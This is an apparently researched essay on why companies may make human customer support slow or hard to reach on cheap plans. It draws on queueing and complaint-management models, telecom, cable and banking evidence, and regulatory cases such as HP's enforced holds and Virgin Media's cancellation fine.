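With two queues, the company can charge 50 for the fast one and 12.50 for a slow one with a 3.75-hour wait. An impatient customer who switched to the slow queue would save 37.50 in price but lose the same amount by waiting, so they have no reason to switch. Revenue rises to 6,250. The patient customers together lose 750 by waiting, none of which the company receives. If staff were busy enough that customers in the slow queue already waited an hour, the company would need to add only 2.75 hours.

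A second queue doesn't always pay. The condition is that

$$\left(1-\frac{c_2}{c_1}\right)\varepsilon_2 > \varepsilon_g,$$

where $c_2$ is the hourly waiting cost of a patient customer. Here $\varepsilon_2$ measures how strongly demand from patient customers responds to a change in price, and $\varepsilon_g$ measures the same for all customers together, both at the best single price. The bracket reflects the fact that every cut in the cheap price has to come with extra waiting, which patient customers also dislike. With waiting costs of 10 and 2, the bracket is 0.8, so patient customers' demand has to be more than 1.25 times as responsive as demand overall.

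The paper's results about staffing matter most for support desks. In a large operation with two queues and some permanently idle staff, practically the whole wait in the slow queue is artificial. With only just enough staff, the artificial part shrinks towards zero, because ordinary congestion keeps the slow queue slow. A company that pays for its staff has little reason to keep some of them permanently idle, and will usually do better to hire fewer people and let the slow queue grow.

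So a cheap tier could have exactly the wait that maximises revenue even if nobody programmed a delay. An investigator looking for idle staff would find none, and the company could truthfully blame high demand. The investigator would have to ask why the company hadn't hired more people, and the answer might again be that they cost too much.

The result changes with three or more tiers. The top tier always goes first, so nearly all the congestion ends up in the bottom tier. However busy the staff were, the middle tier would get answers almost as fast as the top tier unless the company added a delay. If an AI company sells free, mid-priced and expensive plans, the theory suggests looking for artificial delay on the mid-priced plan. The company could instead randomly send some middle-tier customers to the fast queue and the rest to the slow one. That gives the right average wait, but each customer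 gets either an immediate answer or a very long delay.

Idle staff aren't a reliable sign in small operations either. In Afèche's single-server model, strategic delay is sometimes profitable when capacity is relatively plentiful and sometimes when it is relatively scarce.

*Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control for Service Systems* studies a company that can see its queue and change its offers at any moment. The company holds back a patient customer's finished job only when the queue is short, and the total time until release is the same whatever the queue's length. In the base model's numerical tests, holding work back raised revenue by 11% on average and by up to 49%. In customer support, a cheap-tier ticket would take 24 hours on a quiet Sunday as well as on a busy Monday. However, a team that answers all its cheap-tier tickets in one daily batch would produce much the same pattern.

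*Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation* also compares the revenue-maximising queue with one that maximises the total benefit to customers and the company. In a very large system, customers in the second queue all wait practically the same time. A wide and lasting gap in waiting times at a very large support operation is therefore hard to justify as an efficient use of staff. But this assumes the operator can raise the price when demand exceeds capacity. On a free plan it can't, so some queueing may be unavoidable.

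### Complaints that customers drop

A company may also have a reason to make human help tedious even if it has no better plan to sell. Many complaints end in a refund, a replacement or some other redress, and the company saves that expense if the customer gives up.

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a company's choice of how to organise its complaints department. The department has two levels of staff, and the company limits how much the first level can pay out. A dissatisfied customer contacts the first level and can either accept its offer or go through more hassle to reach a manager who can pay more. Customers' losses differ in size, and some claims are not legitimate.

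Suppose one customer has lost 100 and another has lost 25. First-level staff can pay at most 10. A manager would pay in full, but reaching the manager takes time and frustration that each customer values at 20. The customer who lost 100 escalates, because 100 minus 20 is more than 10. The customer who lost 25 would net only 5 by escalating, so they accept the 10. The company pays 110 instead of 125. Together the customers are 35 worse off than if first-level staff had paid in full, because they lose 15 in unpaid compensation and 20 in time and frustration.

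The same arrangement deters false claims. A customer who invents a loss of 100 and thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of fooling the manager can expect to gain only 10 from escalating, which is less than the 20 of hassle it involves.

If reaching the manager cost less than 15, the customer who lost 25 would escalate as well, and the company would save nothing on legitimate claims. Dukes and Zhu's main result is that the two-level structure can be more profitable. An earlier version, *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), states that it is more profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough.

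The research also drew on interviews, and *Why is customer service so bad?*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the incentives inside customer-service departments at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. Most of the companies had at least two levels of staff. It reports that at an Indian call centre working for a seller of language-learning products, first-level staff could offer replacement items or information about an order, but no refunds. Customers who insisted on a refund had to phone the American headquarters during business hours. The interviews show that companies do limit first-level staff in this way, but they don't measure how much money the limits saved or how many of the customers who gave up had a valid claim.

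This motive doesn't require a premium tier, because the company saves money whenever a customer drops a claim or settles it for little money. A company with a single plan could act on it with every customer. The motive can also produce differences between plans. Dukes found that the best structure gives first-level staff more authority when the product is more expensive. So if only the staff who serve premium customers can grant refunds, the company may not be trying to steer basic customers towards the premium plan.

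The fear of losing customers counteracts all this. According to a University of Minnesota summary of the research, companies that depend on customers staying for years use less tiering and offer more redress, and probably raise prices to pay for it. Companies with few competitors have less to fear. AI subscriptions could resemble either case, because they depend on repeat payments but some customers would find it hard to switch.

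An AI agent could easily take over the role of the first-level employee. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates complaint handling, gives an AI service agent instructions that limit it to three material remedies: goodwill, refunds and compensation. Before replying, the agent must consider whether a remedy is justified and, if so, "the lowest suitable level". The researchers wrote these instructions for an experiment, so the instructions aren't evidence of what companies do, but they show that a few sentences are enough to restrict an agent's authority. A company could write different sentences for each plan.

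An AI agent that answers at once also makes the first step of a complaint much quicker than waiting in a phone queue, so more people may complain. A company that wanted to deter small claims would then have to put the hassle at the next step, getting from the agent to a person. This is an inference from the model, and it assumes that the company doesn't let the agent pay small claims itself, although paying them might cost less than arguing about them.

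### HP's fifteen-minute wait

In early 2025 HP provided an unusually clear example of added delay. According to Heise's *Intentional waiting times on the phone*, which relies on internal documents obtained by The Register, HP kept private customers in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and Italy on hold for at least 15 minutes when they called for help with PCs and printers. Recorded messages repeatedly pointed them to HP's website and chatbot. Callers heard that HP was "experiencing longer waiting times", according to Tom's Hardware's *HP intentionally made customers hold for 15 minutes for telephone customer service*.

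A minimum wait applies whether or not someone is free to answer, so congestion did not cause all of this delay. HP reportedly told staff that it wanted to minimise the cost of warranty cases, and checked weekly how many callers gave up and used another contact option. It dropped the policy after the press reported it, and a spokeswoman said customer feedback had shown that phone support is sometimes indispensable.

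None of these reports involves a more expensive plan that let customers skip the wait. HP was trying to reduce calls, and perhaps warranty claims. So a company that makes customers wait even when staff are free isn't necessarily trying to sell an upgrade.

### Telling the motives apart

The table shows which practices each of the three motives could explain. Only the added wait comes from a documented case. The others are practices that one could test for at an AI company.

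| Practice on the cheap plan | To save on staff? | To protect the premium price? | To reduce payouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan openly includes no human help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Callers wait at least 15 minutes even when staff are free | Only if some give up | Yes, if premium callers skip the wait | Yes |
| A phone line or chat exists but is hard to find | Yes | Yes, if premium customers can find it easily | Yes |
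| The AI agent may not transfer a case even when staff are free | Slightly | Yes, if the premium agent may | Yes |
| Staff can't see what the customer told the AI agent | No, because cases take longer | Yes, if staff can see it for premium customers | Yes, if some customers give up |
| The company won't sell a single contact near cost | No | Yes | Yes, if contacts often lead to refunds |

A company that openly sells a plan without human help could have any of these motives. Hiding a contact route is more telling, because it keeps customers from help their plan already includes. But hiding it also saves staff time, so we still can't tell whether the motive is saving money or steering.

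The fifth practice most resembles the case of IBM's printer. Passing the AI agent's record of a conversation to an employee costs almost nothing, and withholding it makes the employee start again. A company that passed on the record only for premium customers would be paying extra to give everyone else worse service. Even then, one would have to rule out a technical reason, such as an older support system on the cheap plan.

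Comparing plans is the most useful way to detect steering. If a hassle disappears when the customer upgrades, and removing it for everyone would cost the company little, protecting the premium price is a likely explanation. If the hassle is the same on every plan, as it seems to have been at HP, the company is more likely trying to save on staff or redress. A change in staffing would also help separate these motives. If support staff gained free time and waits fell only for premium customers, cost would be a poor explanation for the remaining waits.

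### Who loses most without a person?

Steering is profitable only if high-paying customers lose a larger share of the service's value without human help than other customers do. When the help costs money to provide, they must lose a larger share of the surplus, which Anderson and Dana define as what customers would pay minus the company's costs.

The booking example easily meets this condition. If fallback costs 1, adding it raises the surplus from a high user by 96% and from a low user by about 6%. If it costs 3, adding it raises the surplus from a high user by 88% but lowers the surplus from a low user by about 6%.

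Those percentages depend on the assumption that high users value human help at 25 and low users at only 2. The usual argument for such a gap is that people who pay more have more valuable time. A business, for example, loses paid working hours when its staff have to argue with an AI agent. *Dynamic Pricing and Release Time Control* builds this into its model by assuming that impatient customers value the service more than patient ones do, and that their waiting costs are higher by at least the same factor. If a business valued the service five times as much as a holidaymaker did, it would have to lose at least five times as much from each hour's wait to satisfy that assumption.

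But light users may have less to fall back on than a business does, and so lose a larger share of the service's value without human help. Suppose there are 300 low users and 100 high users, and human fallback is worth 8 a month to each of them. Without it, the service is worth 42 to a high user and 12 to a low user. The company then does best by giving everyone fallback at a price of 20, as long as fallback costs less than 8 a month per user. If it costs more than 8, the company does best by giving it to no one. Here the company has no steering motive, and it withholds help only when the help costs more than users would pay for it.

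Neither set of numbers comes from data. Gartner's finding that 87% of customers consider access to a human essential suggests that demand isn't confined to big spenders, but respondents didn't have to pay for the access they called essential, and the figure isn't broken down by what customers pay. One could get better evidence by offering users on each plan single human contacts at randomly chosen prices and recording who buys them.

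People also care about more than time. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers about being passed from one employee to another. Customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first employee explains the case to the second, even when it meant a longer wait. They strongly disliked "cold" transfers, which come with no explanation. So a patient customer on a cheap plan may care a great deal about reaching someone who understands the problem, which a measure of how much people dislike waiting wouldn't capture.

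Hassle costs also differ between people for reasons other than income. In their plain-language account, Dukes and Zhu cite studies and surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs when dealing with customer service. In their model of a two-level system, such customers are less likely to escalate and so receive less redress on average. This is a prediction, and their account gives no payout figures for these groups.

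Hassle works best on different customers depending on whether a company wants to steer people to a better plan or save on redress. Steering requires the hassle to bother high payers proportionally more than low payers, while saving on redress only requires people with a claim to give up. If low payers need human help most and also have the most trouble fighting for it, a company would gain little by using human help to sell upgrades, but could still gain by making low payers give up their claims.

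### What cheaper and better AI changes

The monthly cost of human fallback per user is the number of cases per month that need a person multiplied by the cost of each case. In the example, one case every ten months at a cost of 10 comes to an average of 1 a month.

Whether human help is worth providing on a cheap plan depends on what one case is worth to the user and what it costs the company, not on how often the agent fails. A case is worth 20 to a low user and costs the company 10. If agents failed half as often, the monthly cost of help would fall from 1 to 0.50, but its monthly value to a low user would also halve, from 2 to 1. If each case cost 30, help wouldn't be worth providing however rarely the agent failed.

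The steering motive weakens as agents fail less often. In the market with 300 low users and 100 high users, where fallback cost nothing to provide, the company gained 1,700 a month by removing fallback from the cheap plan. If agents failed half as often, it would gain 850. A company would then lose less by giving everyone access to a person, though it would still have a reason not to.

This calculation assumes that the remaining failures are like the earlier ones, which is doubtful. Dada and colleagues interviewed executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support for universities and colleges. The company trains its chatbots on the most frequent questions first and adds rarer or more complex ones later. The cases left for people are therefore likely to be unusual and may take longer to solve. If the cost of a case rose from 10 to 30, a plan that had been worth staffing for low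 users would no longer be worth staffing. The remaining cases might also matter more to the customer, which would make staffing more worthwhile. Some failures by agents that can cancel a booking are more serious than any a question-answering chatbot could cause.

Human help also costs more per case when there are few cases. A company needs someone available even if only a few users need help each day, and a small team has to be idle for a larger share of its time than a large team to answer as quickly. But once the company is paying for that team, helping one more user on a low tier during a quiet hour costs almost nothing, so the cost of staff time no longer justifies turning that user away.

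Cheaper AI doesn't by itself make human help more expensive. Suppose an automated contact costs 0.50 and a human one costs 10. If the automated cost falls to 0.05, a human contact goes from 20 times as expensive to 200 times, but the company's saving from avoiding a human contact rises only from 9.50 to 9.95. The ratio may still affect how companies think about their plans, particularly free ones, where human help could become most of the cost of serving a user.

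Published savings estimates need care for the same reason. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) cites an average saving of up to $0.70 per customer interaction, and $8 billion a year in banking alone. The estimate dates from 2020, before the current generation of AI agents, and averages over many simple enquiries, so it is a poor guide to the cost of having an employee spend half an hour getting a hotel room back. One would need the current cost of that kind of case to decide whether a company is withholding help because of its cost.

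AI could lower the cost of cases handled by people too, for example by summarising the conversation so that the employee doesn't have to read all of it. Human help would then be worth its cost for more users. If companies still excluded it from cheap plans as the cost per case fell, cost would become a less convincing explanation.

Dada and colleagues model how a company should combine chatbots with staff. A chatbot has a fixed development cost and can handle an almost unlimited number of enquiries, while staff must be paid wages and can be busy. The most profitable choice may be staff alone, a chatbot alone or both, depending on wages and the cost of training the chatbot. In some of their numerical examples, a company that adds a chatbot keeps its staff and has them provide better service.

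Two of the model's assumptions favour that outcome. Customers know how well each channel performs before choosing one, so good service attracts them. The company also earns revenue from each case it resolves. A user on a free AI plan often can't tell in advance how good the human help is, and resolving that user's complaint brings in no revenue, though it may keep the user from leaving.

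## Have telecom companies degraded cheaper service on purpose?

The most careful measurements of how far companies worsen their cheap versions come from American cable television. Cable fits the theory unusually well because each company's larger channel bundle included everything in its smaller one, and most companies had no cable rival in their area. The two main studies measure the quality of the bundles but not customer service, so they can show whether companies worsened a cheap tier, but not whether they did it by limiting access to human help.

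### Cable bundles in 1995

*Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television* (Crawford and Shum, 2007) uses 1995 data on prices, subscribers and channels from 1,042 cable systems. Of these systems, 730 sold one bundle, 240 sold two and 72 sold three.

Where a company sold two bundles, customers paid on average $1.72 per channel for the small one and $1.10 per channel for the large one. This is weak evidence of degradation, because connecting and billing a household costs money whichever bundle it buys, and some channels are worth much more than others.

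So Crawford and Shum worked backwards from the theory, keeping Mussa and Rosen's assumption that value is taste multiplied by quality and assuming that providing quality $q$ costs $q^2/2$. The efficient quality for each customer then equals their taste, and the most profitable quality for the small bundle follows the same formula as in Ghose and Sundararajan's software model. They took the sizes of the two groups from the subscriber numbers. For the tastes, they used those of the customers only just willing to buy each bundle, choosing the values that would make the observed prices the most profitable.

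In Kamas, Utah, 35% of households bought the small bundle at $15.79 and 31% bought the large one at $22.70. The household tastes that fit these figures imply that the small bundle's quality was 15% below the efficient level. Prices in Odessa, Texas, were similar, but only 6% of households bought the small bundle and 60% bought the large one. The estimated shortfall there is 25%, because a company loses little by making the small bundle worse when so few households buy it.

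In all the systems with two bundles, the smaller one fell 45% short on average. This shortfall was worth slightly less to customers than seven popular networks together, including CNN and the Discovery Channel. In systems with three bundles, the middle one fell 11% short and the smallest fell 30% short.

When Crawford and Shum tried steeper cost curves, their estimate of the quality shortfall rose from 45% to as much as 79%, and they warn against relying on the percentages. But much of this sensitivity seems to come from how they measured the shortfall. The 79% is based on comparing quality with the customer's taste, but with their steepest curve, the efficient quality is the square root of that taste. The average taste is 7.74, so the efficient quality is about 2.78. The estimated quality of 1.57 is then 44% too low, close to the original result. The figures for systems with three bundles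 also barely change when calculated this way.

The more serious weakness is that the formula always puts the small bundle below the efficient level, so the study can estimate how large the degradation was if the theory is right, but it can't test the theory.

### What satellite television changed

A later study allowed for quality being either too low or too high, and found that cable companies set it too high. Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2018), in *Quality overprovision in cable television markets*, followed 3,931 cable systems between 1997 and 2006. They measured a bundle's quality by counting its networks, weighting each by the average fee cable companies paid for it. They then estimated what customers would pay for quality and what it cost to provide, and calculated which prices and bundles would most benefit customers and companies combined.

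| Bundle | Change in quality at the ideal | Change in price at the ideal | Change in quality if prices stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −23% | −33% | +55% |
| Middle | −37% | −59% | +7% |
| High | −55% | −74% | +7% |

The final version, *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (2019), reports the same range of distortions. At the ideal prices and qualities, customers' total benefit would more than double, although the companies would make no profit.

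The last column complicates the finding of overprovision. At the prices companies charged, the low bundle contained too little. Customers as a whole would have gained from better bundles at the same prices, but they would have gained more from smaller and much cheaper ones.

Crawford and colleagues attribute the overprovision to satellite television, which offered larger bundles than cable. Satellite had only 3.4% of the pay-TV market in 1995, but it became a much stronger rival after a 1999 law let it carry local channels. Cable companies then had a reason to enlarge their bundles to keep customers from leaving. In a simulation of a typical two-bundle system in Evansville, Illinois, the quality of the large bundle was about 80% above the ideal with satellite competition and equal to the ideal without it. Most companies that sold only one bundle still offered too little quality.

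Competition explains only part of the difference between the studies. Crawford and Shum's formula would still have shown degradation in the later data, because it cannot give any other result. But the studies agree that a cable company without a high-quality rival tends to worsen its cheap bundle.

Competition may improve human help less than it improved channel offerings, since support is harder to compare before subscribing. Crawford and Shum cite a 2002 assessment from the American Customer Satisfaction Index that cable was among its worst-performing industries, at a time when competition was making bundles larger. Customers were also unhappy about prices, so the low rating doesn't establish that support was poor.

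### Do budget brands answer more slowly?

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, publishes good data on how quickly phone companies answer calls. Its *Comparing customer service* (2025) found that mobile customers waited an average of 1 minute 52 seconds in 2024, and broadband and landline customers 2 minutes 1 second. Ofcom now makes this comparison every two years, and the 2025 edition was still the latest listed in *How our consumer supervision work protects telecoms customers* (2026).

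Some companies sell broadband under several brands. BT owns EE and the budget brand Plusnet, and Sky owns the cheaper NOW. If these companies used phone queues to push customers towards the expensive brand, callers to the budget brand should wait longer. The table compares Ofcom's figures for 2024 with its waiting times for 2021. Waiting times and abandoned calls cover broadband and landline together, while the last two columns cover only broadband.

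| Brand | Average wait, 2021 | Average wait, 2024 | Callers who gave up, 2024 | Satisfied with complaint handling, 2024 | Complaints to Ofcom per 100,000 customers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 1:46 | 3:33 | 14% | 55% | 39 |
| EE | 0:53 | 2:53 | 10% | 66% | 52 |
| Plusnet | 2:07 | 0:50 | 3% | 65% | 28 |
| Sky | 2:17 | 0:46 | 2% | 63% | 21 |
| NOW | 0:31 | 0:46 | 2% | – | 65 |

In 2024 Plusnet's callers waited less than a quarter as long as BT's. Three years earlier they had waited longer than callers to BT or EE. Plusnet's wait then rose again, from 47 seconds in early 2025 to 2 minutes 12 seconds in the next quarter, according to Choose's *Plusnet remains the least complained-about broadband provider*. Such large swings look more like the result of changes in staffing or the number of calls than of a settled policy of making budget customers wait.

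Sky and NOW answered equally quickly in 2024, but NOW's customers complained to Ofcom roughly three times as often. Their complaints could have been about faults or bills as well as support, so the difference doesn't show that NOW gave worse help once someone answered.

Cheap mobile brands don't consistently do worse either. The four companies that ran their own networks had average waits ranging from 29 seconds at Vodafone to 3 minutes 27 seconds at O2. Lebara, which uses Vodafone's network, answered in 15 seconds, and Tesco Mobile, which uses O2's, in 20. Lyca Mobile took almost 3 minutes. Ofcom doesn't rank these brands by price, but 95% of Lebara and Tesco Mobile customers were satisfied with value for money, compared with 83% across the industry. An Ofcom director described the smaller companies' results as "competition in action" in *Telecoms companies up their game on complaint handling,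 but more to do* (2025).

Tesco Mobile also did better on complaints, with 68% of its customers satisfied with how it handled them, compared with 63% of O2's. However, differences in what customers expect or how they use their phones could affect how they rate complaint handling. The two companies share a network, yet 88% of Tesco Mobile customers were satisfied with their reception, compared with only 73% of O2's.

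### Brands without a phone queue

A company can also offer a cheap brand without phone support. O2's giffgaff has traditionally handled support online without a call centre, so it has no entry in Ofcom's waiting times. Ofcom's *Annex 3 approach to obtaining and analysing information from providers* also leaves SMARTY, Three's budget brand, out of the waiting times and includes it only in the figures on how customers make contact. The industry average therefore excludes the customers with the least access to phone support.

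giffgaff's customers don't seem unhappy about it. Only 5% of those who complained were dissatisfied with how the company handled the complaint, compared with 11% across the industry. It completely resolved 49% of complaints at the first contact, almost the same as the average of 50%. In early 2026 it generated 1 complaint to Ofcom per 100,000 customers in a quarter and O2 generated 3, according to figures from ISPreview.

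One explanation is that giffgaff attracts people who rarely need to phone customer service. They lose almost nothing without a phone line, while customers who rely on calls will pay for another brand. This is close to McAfee's ideal crimp. But running a brand without a call centre also saves on staff, so cost could explain the missing phone line just as well. To settle the question, O2 would have to reveal whether giffgaff could add a phone line at a price its customers would accept, and whether it had decided against this to protect O2's more expensive plans.

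### Priority lines

A company might also answer customers on premium plans first, or send its most valuable customers to its best staff. Ofcom's averages don't show this, because they combine all of a company's plans. Suppose half of a company's callers wait 10 seconds on a priority line, while the other half wait 3 minutes 52 seconds. The company's average would be 2 minutes 1 second, the same as the broadband industry's average in 2024.

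*Compare providers for the best mobile and broadband customer service*, from New Zealand's Commerce Commission, has the same problem. It ranks companies on how quickly they answer the phone. To find out whether companies use priority lines to sell upgrades, a regulator would at least have to collect waiting times by plan.

Phone service can be poor even without tiers. Of the companies Ofcom compared in 2024, KCOM had the longest average wait, at 7 minutes 9 seconds. For decades it was practically the only phone company in Hull, so weak competition is a more obvious explanation than steering, though one company is too little evidence to be sure.

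### Virgin Media's cancellation line

The evidence is much clearer that one company worsened phone help for customers who wanted to leave. In July 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined Virgin Media £28 million for obstructing cancellations, probably on millions of calls. Investigators found that staff deliberately dropped calls, made unnecessary transfers and put callers on hold for no reason. The company's commission scheme effectively rewarded staff for doing so. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media's compliance with contract termination and complaints handling rules* (2023), a case page updated in 2026, dates the breach from January 2022 to September 2024.

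Virgin Media had two levels of staff, and only the second could process a cancellation. More than a million customers had to repeat their request before the company would act on it, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom clobbers Virgin Media O2 with record £28m fine over cancellation failings*. The company admitted the breaches, which reduced Ofcom's fine by a third.

Virgin Media's handling of cancellation calls resembles the complaints departments that Dukes and Zhu studied, where first-level staff can't give customers what they want and some customers give up. The company gained by keeping customers who would otherwise have stopped paying. Saving on staff is a poor explanation for the needless holds and transfers, because they make calls longer. Virgin Media made this service worse on purpose, but it did so to keep people who were trying to leave, not to move customers on cheap plans to better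 ones.

The problem was hard to see in ordinary service statistics. Virgin Media's average wait in 2024 was 2 minutes 17 seconds, only 16 seconds above the industry average and shorter than the year before. That measurement stops when an employee answers, and much of the obstruction happened afterward. Satisfaction with complaint handling was more informative. Virgin Media's was 53%, the lowest among the broadband companies Ofcom rated, and the company also resolved the smallest share of complaints at first contact, 38%.

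Few of the affected customers seem to have complained to the regulator. Ofcom received 1,881 complaints about difficulty cancelling, according to SCL's *Ofcom fines Virgin Media £28 million for repeatedly preventing customers from cancelling* (2026). That is fewer than two for every thousand customers who had to repeat their request, although the complaints may not cover the whole period.

### California's free operator

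California has had a minimum standard for reaching a person by phone since the 1990s. The Telecommunications Customer Service Act of 1993, reproduced in Justia's *Article 4. Telecommunication Services* (2010), directs the state's utilities commission to require phone companies to give customers free access to a live operator by dialling 0. The commission must apply this policy to all telecom providers in the state, and the text makes no exception for cheap plans.

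The provision is still in the state's code, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* (2025) and a copy from Counsel Stack (2026), but that doesn't show that dialling 0 reaches a person at every phone company today. The law also doesn't require the operator to have the authority to correct a bill or restore a service, so it guarantees less than human escalation.

The law lets the commission authorise charges for operator assistance after the operator answers. Some American mobile companies similarly charge customers extra to pay a bill through an employee, while paying online is free. Such a fee covers real staff time, so it would suggest steering only if it were far above cost and premium customers were exempt. A fee for correcting a wrong bill would do more harm than a fee for taking a payment, because the customer may have no free way to get the error fixed.

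California has since added a rule that requires landline companies and fixed internet phone providers with at least 5,000 lines to answer 80% of customer service calls within 60 seconds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *General Order 133-E Background* from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The rule guarantees quick access to a person only if being answered by an automated system doesn't count.

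AT&T, T-Mobile and two industry groups challenged the decision behind the new rules. The commission refused to reopen it and closed the proceeding (*Order Modifying Decision 25-09-031 and Denying Rehearing of the Decision as Modified*, 2026). The original decision had left rules for mobile service to a second phase of that proceeding (CPUC, 2025), so mobile rules will presumably need a new proceeding. California's 2026 law on access to a human exempts telecom companies, which makes the commission's older, narrower rules more important for phone customers.

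Cable television gives some idea of how a minimum standard can affect a cheap tier. In 1995, federal rules required cable companies to offer a tier with all the local broadcast stations, and local authorities could register to regulate basic prices. Crawford and Shum found that where an authority had registered, the low and middle bundles were about 24% better. Those bundles cost about $3.55 more a month, but their buyers got roughly 17% more quality per dollar, while buyers of the top bundle got about 2% less.

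Regulation may not have caused these differences, because authorities could have registered in response to the service companies already offered. Crawford and Shum tried to correct for this by using the share of each county's population living in rural areas, where organising regulation is harder. The corrected estimates of the improvement in quality were larger, but too imprecise to rule out that regulation had no effect.

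## Do banks give poorer customers less access to people?

Many banks give more personal service to customers who keep more money with them. American studies find that people in poorer areas complain more about mortgages and are less likely to get money back when they complain about a financial company. But these studies didn't measure whether customers with small balances find it harder to reach an employee, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from a lack of human help.

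### What a balance threshold costs

Banks often offer tiers of service based on how much money a client has with them, as Haendler and Heimer (2021) note in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*. A bank might give customers above a threshold a named adviser or a dedicated phone line, or set up its phone system to recognise them and answer them first.

A minimum balance works partly like a price. Suppose a bank offers premier service to anyone who keeps 100,000 in an account that pays one percentage point less interest than the customer could get elsewhere. The service costs that customer 1,000 a year in lost interest. A customer with total savings of 3,000 can't buy it, however much they would pay for an adviser. A monthly plan for an AI agent is more open in this respect, because a user who badly needs help from a person could upgrade for a month.

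Costs alone could explain tiers like these. If a bank earns 2% a year on deposits, a balance of 1,000 brings in 20 and a balance of 100,000 brings in 2,000. Two phone calls that cost the bank 10 each would use up everything it earns from the smaller account in a year.

The bank can see its customers' balances, so it also has less reason to steer them than a seller who can't tell which customers would pay more. Worse basic service might still persuade someone with savings at several banks to move enough money to reach the threshold, but it can't persuade people with nothing to move. If a bank did worsen its basic tier for this reason, it would gain only from its richer customers, but the poorer ones would get the same bad service.

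### Fees for basic answers

Some large banks have charged customers for basic information that was critical to fixing a problem with an account, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that handles complaints about financial companies. The CFPB objected to this in 2023. Its examples of reasonable requests included the original account agreement and details of recurring withdrawals.

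The agency set out its legal view in an advisory opinion, *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (CFPB, 2023). The opinion interprets a law that requires large banks and credit unions to answer customers' requests for account information in a timely manner but doesn't mention fees. According to American Banker's *CFPB clamps down on 'excessive' account information fees*, a senior official argued that charging a fee would generally break the law by unreasonably impeding such requests, and that the fees could exceed the reasonable cost of answering. Nobody had enforced the law until then.

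A bank's fee for help from a person, like a phone company's charge for operator help, suggests that the bank is steering poorer customers away from staff only if the fee is far above cost and premier customers are exempt. The fee could also reduce the refunds the bank pays, because customers who can't find out what a recurring withdrawal is for will struggle to dispute it. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on each bank's fees, waivers and costs.

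The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), because the CFPB was still reviewing the documents. The underlying law didn't change, so large banks still have to answer these requests, but the CFPB's warning that charging for the answer is generally illegal is no longer in effect.

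### The 2023 study of bank chatbots

In the same year, the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* examined the effects of banks placing chatbots between customers and staff. The ten largest American commercial banks all used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

The CFPB drew on complaints it had received. One customer had a credit card payment due that day and couldn't get past the virtual assistant to anyone who could take it, so they expected a late fee. Another had received a demand for a debt they said wasn't theirs, but the company's chat kept telling them to log in, and they had no account. The agency called such cases "doom loops".

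It also warned that a chatbot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words. The bank doesn't start investigating a disputed payment until it recognises the dispute. Even then, a chatbot that can only repeat the bank's records can't help a customer who says those records are wrong.

The CFPB suggested that some companies might deliberately replace people with automated systems to raise revenue or "minimize write offs", since these systems may be less likely to waive fees. The agency named no bank that had acted on this motive of saving on redress. The motive of cutting staff costs has at least as much support, because banks introduced chatbots largely for that reason. The study doesn't compare customers with different balances, so it provides no evidence that banks steer poorer customers away from people.

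The complaints can't show how often chatbots failed, because people whose problem the chatbot solved had no reason to write to a regulator. Much of the industry also used simple rule-based systems at the time, and a current AI agent would be far better at recognising a dispute that a customer describes in their own words. But the agent could still act on the dispute only in ways the bank had authorised.

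A less dated observation in the study is that bank customers usually learn how hard it is to reach a person only when something goes wrong.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

At least one large bank has cut human support because of AI and then reversed the decision. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said automating simple queries would get customers help faster, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* mentions a claim that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

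The staff's union gave a very different account in the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank restored the jobs and apologised. It said it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

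Even if the claimed reduction was accurate, it looks too small to justify the cuts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week across 45 jobs is about nine calls per employee per working day. Nine calls would fill a day only if each took around 50 minutes, and a bot that handles simple queries presumably takes over the short ones.

The bank seems to have misjudged how many calls staff would still have to take. Neither side blamed wrong answers from the bot or mentioned a difference between richer and poorer customers, so the case fits cost-cutting better than steering poorer customers to the bot. The case was also small relative to the bank's contact-centre staff of about 2,400.

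The employees still answering the phones noticed the problem. A company that offers an AI agent with no human fallback has no such employees, so it would have to learn about unmet demand some other way. Information Age also reports that Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, rehired some of its customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots.

### Who gets money back?

The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from complaints to the CFPB. The agency forwards each complaint to the company and tries to get the customer a response within 15 days. Haendler and Heimer analysed complaints about mortgages, credit reports and other financial products filed between January 2014 and March 2020. They used each customer's zip code to find the median income and the share of African American residents in the surrounding county.

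Companies paid the customer something in 5.06% of complaints. The rate was 4.21% for the fifth of complaints from the lowest-income areas and 6.26% for the fifth from the highest-income areas. It was 3.95% where the African American share of the population was largest and 5.92% where it was smallest. By either measure, customers in the disadvantaged areas were about a third less likely to get money.

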